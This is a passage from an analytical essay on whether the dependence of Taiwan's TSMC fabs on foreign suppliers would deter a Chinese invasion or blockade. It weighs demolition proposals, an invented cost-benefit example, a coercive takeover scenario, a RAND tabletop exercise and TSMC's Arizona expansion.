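In August 2026 the Taiwanese site yam News summarised a more attractive proposal from a Beijing-based social media account on Taiwan affairs, whose name means roughly "watching the game from the lakeside". The author suggests guaranteeing that after unification TSMC would keep control of its own business and technology and gain access to the mainland's huge market, and that its smaller suppliers and ordinary Taiwanese would share in the profits. This is commentary, not an official promise. The author also credits the company's success partly to global collaboration, but the summary contains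 no plan for keeping TSMC's foreign suppliers after a war.

### What would demolition add?

Destroying the fabs might add little to China's punishment for invading. In a reply to McKinney and Harris, Eric Chan of the US Air Force argued that any war over Taiwan would do China so much economic damage that losing the chip industry as well would hardly matter. Roger Cliff of the Army War College described Chan's reply in a podcast also called *Broken Nest* (2022). He agreed on this point, noting that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year. He still thought the proposal had some value, because anything that makes an invasion worse for China helps to deter it. But demolition adds much to China's losses only if the fabs would otherwise have kept running.

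The second aim is to keep the fabs from China. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks demolition is unnecessary here too, because Washington could bar American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from helping an occupier. These are poor examples, since mainland Chinese fabs still make advanced chips without these companies' support. The argument is much stronger for ASML's EUV machines and Japanese photoresist, but the Netherlands and Japan, as well as Washington, would decide whether to withhold them.

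The value of demolition depends on what would happen to the fab without it. If the fab would stop anyway, demolition would mainly prevent China from restarting it years later or taking the machines apart to learn from them. If the fab would only be degraded or frozen, the case for demolition is much stronger, because it would deny China chips it could have used. But the lines most likely to keep running are the older ones. China can already make many of the chips they produce, and the advocates of demolition care more about advanced chips.

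In *Deterrence Gap* (2024), McKinney and Harris answer their critics and change part of their argument. They conclude that because the United States barred China from buying the most advanced chips in October 2022, China now has less to lose if TSMC is destroyed and more to gain by capturing it. The silicon shield, in their view, has become a "Silicon Magnet". They think Washington should have kept China dependent on Taiwanese chips for as long as possible. They add that if China learned to do without Taiwan's chips before America did, China could itself threaten to destroy TSMC and demand a settlement.

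McKinney and Harris call it "deeply naive" to assume that China could never make use of a captured TSMC. They think it would build its own network of suppliers around the fabs and use bribery and coercion to get the staff it needed. But they estimate that recreating the whole EUV supply chain could take China until the end of the decade or longer, which supports Chen Ming-tong's position for the first few years after an invasion. McKinney and Harris have a better case over ten or fifteen years, when intact fabs might be worth a lot to a patient occupier. They still recommend threatening "scorched tech", though now as a stopgap until Taiwan has stronger defences.

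Threatening to destroy the fabs adds less deterrence if Beijing already expects foreign suppliers to stay away. To use invented numbers, suppose Beijing sees an 80 percent chance that suppliers would stay away and, independently, a 30 percent chance that somebody would destroy the fabs. Without the threat of demolition, it has a 20 percent chance of getting usable fabs. With the threat, the chance is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percent, a drop of 6 points. If Beijing instead thinks suppliers are only 30 percent likely to stay away, the same threat lowers its chance from 70 percent to 49 percent, a drop of 21 points. Anyone who wants to threaten demolition must therefore think that the suppliers or their governments would probably give in.

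### Moving the engineers instead

Evacuating the engineers would make the fabs harder to use without destroying anything, and the engineers could come back if Taiwan won. But it would be very difficult. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, think it unlikely, because somebody would have to identify the irreplaceable people, get them off the island during an invasion, and rely on them to return later. Many would presumably refuse to go without their families. Seeing the chip engineers leave first could also hurt morale among soldiers and everyone else.

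McKinney and Harris doubt that a shortage of staff would stop China, since a tenth of Taiwan's expert chip workforce has already moved there, although those people moved by choice and in peacetime.

### Which threat would Beijing believe?

Destroying the fabs would be Taiwan's decision, and Taiwan has said repeatedly that it won't do it. Yadav and Reason expect Beijing to find a Taiwanese threat to destroy them unconvincing. They add that Taiwan might take American advice to destroy the fabs as a sign that little American help was coming. A Taiwanese president would also have to decide while the battle was unresolved and the island's economic future was at stake. An American threat might be more believable, because the United States would be sacrificing another country's factories, but it would badly damage the alliance it was meant to protect.

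The fabs would lose their supplies without any decision by Taiwan. In the first weeks, hardly anyone else would need to decide anything either, because few companies would send engineers or chemicals into a war zone. Keeping supplies cut off would be harder later, when the rest of the world would be desperate for chips and Beijing could offer to sell them to any country that helped it restart the fabs. McKinney and Harris point out that many countries went on buying Russian oil and gas after the invasion of Ukraine, and Yadav and Reason doubt that anyone could maintain effective sanctions on China for long.

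The Russian comparison is probably too pessimistic, though. Russia needed only some countries to keep buying its oil, but a fab needs all of its critical suppliers. China would have to win over every country that controls something it cannot replace. Any one of them could keep the most advanced lines shut, as the Dutch could by refusing to let ASML help.

Refusing to supply the fabs also leaves governments something to bargain with. If they were intact, governments could offer to resume supplies if China withdrew, or help a liberated Taiwan get the fabs running again.

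## Would the prospect of useless fabs deter China?

If captured fabs stopped working, China would not gain TSMC's chipmaking capacity, and it could no longer buy the chips it now gets from Taiwan. Liu made both points, and he made the second when he said that people would "think twice". Whether these losses would deter an invasion depends mostly on how much China wants Taiwan for other reasons.

### An invented example

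Suppose China's leaders could score the results of a successful invasion in arbitrary units, with leaving Taiwan alone as 0. Ruling Taiwan is worth 100 to them politically, TSMC's working fabs are worth 20, and the losses from the war come to 90. Invading then gains them 100 + 20 − 90 = 30.

If the fabs would be useless, China's leaders no longer count the 20 they would get from working fabs. Their gain from invading falls to 10, so they still invade. If China would also lose 15 because it could no longer buy TSMC's chips, invading would leave it 5 worse off, so its leaders don't invade. But if they value Taiwan at 150 politically, they gain 45 despite both effects.

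| | Taiwan worth 100 politically | Taiwan worth 150 politically |
|---|---|---|
| Fabs keep working | 30 | 80 |
| Fabs useless | 10 | 60 |
| Fabs useless, and China loses the chips it used to buy | −5 | 45 |

With these numbers, useless fabs and lost chips change the decision only if the political value is between 70 and 105. Below 70, China wouldn't invade even to get working fabs, and above 105, it would invade anyway. So the prospect of losing the chips can change a decision that is already close, but it has little effect on a leader who wants Taiwan badly enough.

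### The network behind TSMC

In *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), the political scientists Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten examine whether dependence of the kind Liu described keeps the peace. They argue that what countries trade matters more than how much they trade. An invader can capture an oil field and use the oil, as Japan did in Indonesia in the Second World War, but it can't capture everything a chip fab needs, because the suppliers are spread over several countries.

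They tested this with qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that tend to go with an outcome, in this case whether an international crisis escalated. They conclude that complex supply chains generally promote peace, and that moving production back home can unintentionally undermine it.

This is weak evidence about Taiwan. No past crisis involved anything much like today's chip industry, and countries that build complicated products together often have other reasons to get along. But a study of crises leaves out disputes that trade kept from becoming crises, so it could also understate the effect.

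Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, apply the argument to TSMC and quote Liu in support. They argue that if TSMC needed only Taiwanese inputs, its success would tempt China to invade, because the fabs would work for whoever held them. In their view, an invasion would be self-defeating because TSMC depends on foreign suppliers, who also depend on one another. They call this network the "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. On this view, ASML protects Taiwan about as much as TSMC does.

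That seems to explain correctly why the fabs would make a poor prize, but it removes only the 20 in the example and leaves the 100 unchanged. Pham and Scholten themselves say that war could still happen with the supply chains intact.

Pham and Scholten, like McKinney and Harris, think American export controls weaken the deterrent, because the more foreign suppliers China replaces, the less it has to lose in a war. If China lost 5 instead of 15 from going without TSMC's chips, the invasion in the example would leave it 5 better off instead of 5 worse off. They admit that someone who expects a war soon might reasonably prefer to hold China back now. China still has something to lose, since Washington has cleared Nvidia's H200 AI chips, which TSMC makes, for sale to about ten Chinese companies.

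TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, put the economic argument more simply in October 2022, saying that China will not invade if it wants "economic well-being", according to AsiaNews' *For its own 'well-being', China won’t invade Taiwan, says TSMC founder* (2022). But China's leaders could want economic well-being and still want control of Taiwan more.

### What Beijing wants

The Council on Foreign Relations article that opposed destroying the fabs argues that China's desire for Taiwan is older than the chip industry and would be just as strong if the island were a poor farming society. If so, neither the hope of getting TSMC nor the prospect of finding it in ruins would have much influence on the decision to invade.

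The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* is slightly less dismissive. It accepts that chips discourage an attack by making the use of force more damaging to China, but expects China to attack regardless of the consequences if Taiwan formally declared independence. In the example, not invading would then no longer count as 0. If China's leaders rated the permanent loss of Taiwan at −30, they would prefer an invasion they rated at −5.

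Beijing's statements fit this account. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in May 2026, Chinese state media reported that Xi called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations" and warned of conflict if the issue was mishandled. Sherry Hsiao describes the meeting in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published that September. Xi has also tied his legacy to gaining control of Taiwan.

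Hsiao adds that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. Hsiao argues that this would work against Xi if he mainly wanted Taiwan for its fabs. That doesn't quite follow, because a government planning to invade would also want its companies to stop depending on TSMC first. The proposal may show that Beijing doesn't expect to use the fabs, but it would also reduce the harm to China from losing them.

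China's political reasons for wanting Taiwan don't explain why it hasn't invaded. The Communist Party has wanted the island since 1949, and Mao was content to wait. The damage from a war and the risk of losing it are presumably part of why China has held off. Losing chips would add to that damage, but probably not much compared with the fighting, sanctions and lost trade.

### Could China gain from losing the fabs?

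Claus Aasholm, who analyses the chip business, suggests in *What if China doesn't want TSMC's factories* (2024) that losing the fabs might not harm China at all. He asks whether an invasion plan might be based on wiping out Taiwan's chip industry, but says that he is no expert in geopolitics and has no indication that this is about to happen.

TechSpot reports that his reasoning is based on market share. Taiwan has 22 percent of the world's chip market, South Korea 28 percent and China 12 percent. If a war removed both Taiwan and South Korea from the market, China would have about a third of what was left and become the leading supplier. The United States would have to buy chips from China until it had built enough fabs of its own, which could set American electronics back 15 to 20 years.

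The arithmetic is wrong, though. Taking away 50 of every 100 chips leaves 50, and China's 12 would be 24 percent of those, not a third. If only Taiwan's industry disappeared, China would have 12 out of 78, or about 15 percent, and South Korea would be far ahead with 36 percent. The argument therefore depends on the war destroying South Korea's chip industry too. And a bigger share of a smaller total wouldn't give China more chips. China would still lose the ones it gets from TSMC, and its customers abroad would be poorer.

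The idea is more plausible for AI, where the United States has more to lose. The United States has 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has about 15 percent, according to Pham and Scholten. Nvidia's next AI system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 supply chain partners in Taiwan, and OpenAI went to TSMC for its first in-house AI chip, according to Hsiao. A Chinese leader who feared falling behind in AI might accept the loss of Taiwan's fabs because it would slow the United States more than China.

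But the chips already in American data centres would keep working, so China would not catch up right away. Hsiao also thinks the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance much less for Beijing than for Washington.

### Taking TSMC without a war

Liu was asked about an invasion, which would almost automatically cut the fabs off from their suppliers. But *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes a way for China to gain control of TSMC while those suppliers keep delivering.

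In their scenario, China begins live-fire exercises around Taiwan in May 2027. It makes ships and aircraft stop for inspection on the mainland side, insurers warn shipping companies away, and food and fuel on the island run low. But Xi personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that shipments to and from the fabs are safe, as are shipments of coal and gas to the power stations that supply them. The White House doesn't send forces through the exercise zones.

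By August TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. China's state chip fund and the Chinese foundry SMIC then offer to buy 51 percent of the company. Beijing will protect traffic to the island if TSMC and Taipei accept, but the exercises may go on for months if they refuse. The threats would have cut the price of the stake from $357 billion to $153 billion.

Collins and Erickson call this unlikely but dangerous, and Liu's claim offers little protection against it. ASML's spare parts and Japanese photoresist would keep arriving unless foreign governments stopped them. Those governments would have to cut off a TSMC that was still working and take the blame for the resulting shortage. Collins and Erickson think it very plausible that American allies and powerful groups in the United States would refuse.

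The staff might be a bigger obstacle. Collins and Erickson point out that it is much harder to force people to do a job well than to stop them from doing something. They think that even a little "quiet quitting" could badly damage production, and that some workers might sabotage the machines.

They also suggest ways to block the purchase. Taiwan's government could hold a "golden share", which would let it veto a takeover. TSMC could give its employees stock options that would become void if China took control. American courts could freeze shares sold under threat, which would matter because American investors held 41 percent of the TSMC shares traded in Taipei. These measures would make a quick purchase harder, but Taiwan's government could give up its veto if it were desperate to end a blockade.

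A harsher blockade that also stopped fuel and chemicals would shut the fabs without anyone landing on the island. Pham and Scholten think the threat of losing foreign suppliers could deter blockades too, provided governments say in advance what would trigger a cutoff and what would end it. They concede that the threat works best against a full invasion.

### What could Washington do?

Liu's claim is about what China would lose, but the United States would lose the chips as well. RAND, an American research organisation, explored the American side in a tabletop exercise, in which players from the US government, Congress and industries that need chips talked through their decisions in an imagined crisis. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise.

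RAND gave the players two scenarios. Both begin in 2025, when China demands unification, starts inspecting all cargo to and from Taiwan, and forbids the island to sell high-end chips to the United States. In the first, Taiwan agrees to unify after a year. The fabs keep running, and China's share of the world's high-end logic chips (the kind that do the computing) rises from 2 percent to 43 percent. The government players wanted to immediately restrict what the fabs could get from America. The industry players wanted to carry on as usual and saw their own government as the main risk.

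In the second scenario, Taiwan refuses to unify but tries to avoid a fight. It stops selling high-end chips to anyone, hoping to appease China while limiting damage to its relations with Washington. China responds by cutting Taiwan's fuel supply, and the fabs shut down. The world loses 41 percent of its capacity for high-end logic chips and 35 percent for simpler ones. Martin and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to replace the lost capacity, based on assumptions they call optimistic.

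The designers had ruled out going to war, so the players could either stop supporting Taiwan, hoping the fabs would reopen under Chinese control, or support it and accept a depression. Martin and colleagues report that the United States never gained an advantage in either scenario.

The first of these options is a problem for Liu's claim, because it would mean Washington letting the fabs run for China. That would be much harder to accept after a bloody invasion than after a blockade. But there would be pressure to restore the chip supply in both cases, and Beijing would know that.

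The exercise can't show whether useless fabs would deter China. RAND's staff scripted China's moves, and no teams played American allies. The exercise also ruled out war, which is probably Beijing's greatest fear. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the results were not definitive. They sensibly suggest looking at who could withstand the loss of Taiwan's chips for longer. China might build new fabs faster, but it would also suffer as its foreign customers became poorer.

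Martin and colleagues recommend moving some production out of Taiwan. They argue that this would help Taiwan too, because Americans would be more willing to support the island if they had less to lose from a stoppage. Pham and Scholten expect the reverse, that an America with enough chips of its own would be less willing to defend Taiwan.

### The shield in late 2026

TSMC is now following something like RAND's advice. In July 2026 it added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, enough for at least four more two-nanometre fabs (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). It can afford to because AI has made its chips so valuable; its second-quarter profit was $22 billion, 77 percent more than a year earlier (Deng, 2026, *TSMC pledges extra US$100b for Arizona fab expansion*). On 4 December TSMC broke ground on the fifth phase of the Arizona site, where it aims to make three-nanometre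 chips by the third quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion*).

People disagree widely about how far this will reduce America's dependence. Trump expects the United States to have half of the world's chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in October that he didn't know how Trump had calculated this, and that Taiwan would probably still have 70 to 80 percent in 2035, according to the Chinese state-run Global Times. TrendForce forecasts that Taiwan will have about 55 percent of advanced output by 2030, which is lower than Kung's estimate, perhaps because it counts different chips. Hsiao doubts that the American fabs will be ready soon enough to matter in the AI race, partly because Arizona is short of workers and water.

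Some Taiwanese fear that the shield is weakening anyway. Tseng Hsien-ying, a Taipei city councillor and former TSMC engineer, said that losing money, staff, technology and orders to other countries could gradually weaken it within two to five years. Global Times has an interest in spreading such fears, but Taiwanese media were discussing them too.

RAND and the two political scientists may both be partly right about American willingness to fight. Fabs in Arizona would make a war less painful for the United States and also give it less reason to join one. They probably strengthen Liu's claim, though, because a country with its own supply of advanced chips could stop ASML and the other suppliers from supplying a captured TSMC for much longer. Even Pham and Scholten accept the Arizona fabs as a hedge, as long as the United States doesn't try to bring the entire supply chain home.

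Lyle Goldstein worries instead that the shield might give Washington too strong a reason to defend Taiwan. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, writes that TSMC's investment in Arizona gives the United States a large economic interest in protecting Taiwan, and may come to look like a bribe. In his view, guarding chip factories could never justify a war with a nuclear-armed China. His objection to the Arizona fabs is slightly odd, since they should make America less dependent on the Taiwanese ones, as he admits they would in theory.

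But if Goldstein is right about the effect on Washington, TSMC might deter China even if every captured fab kept working. An invader that expects to fight the United States faces much heavier losses, which would raise the 90 in the example. Better Taiwanese defences would raise it too. David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei in June 2026 that nothing could replace Taiwan's part in the AI supply chain for the foreseeable future, but that spending too little on defence against a stronger enemy would be concerning (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*).
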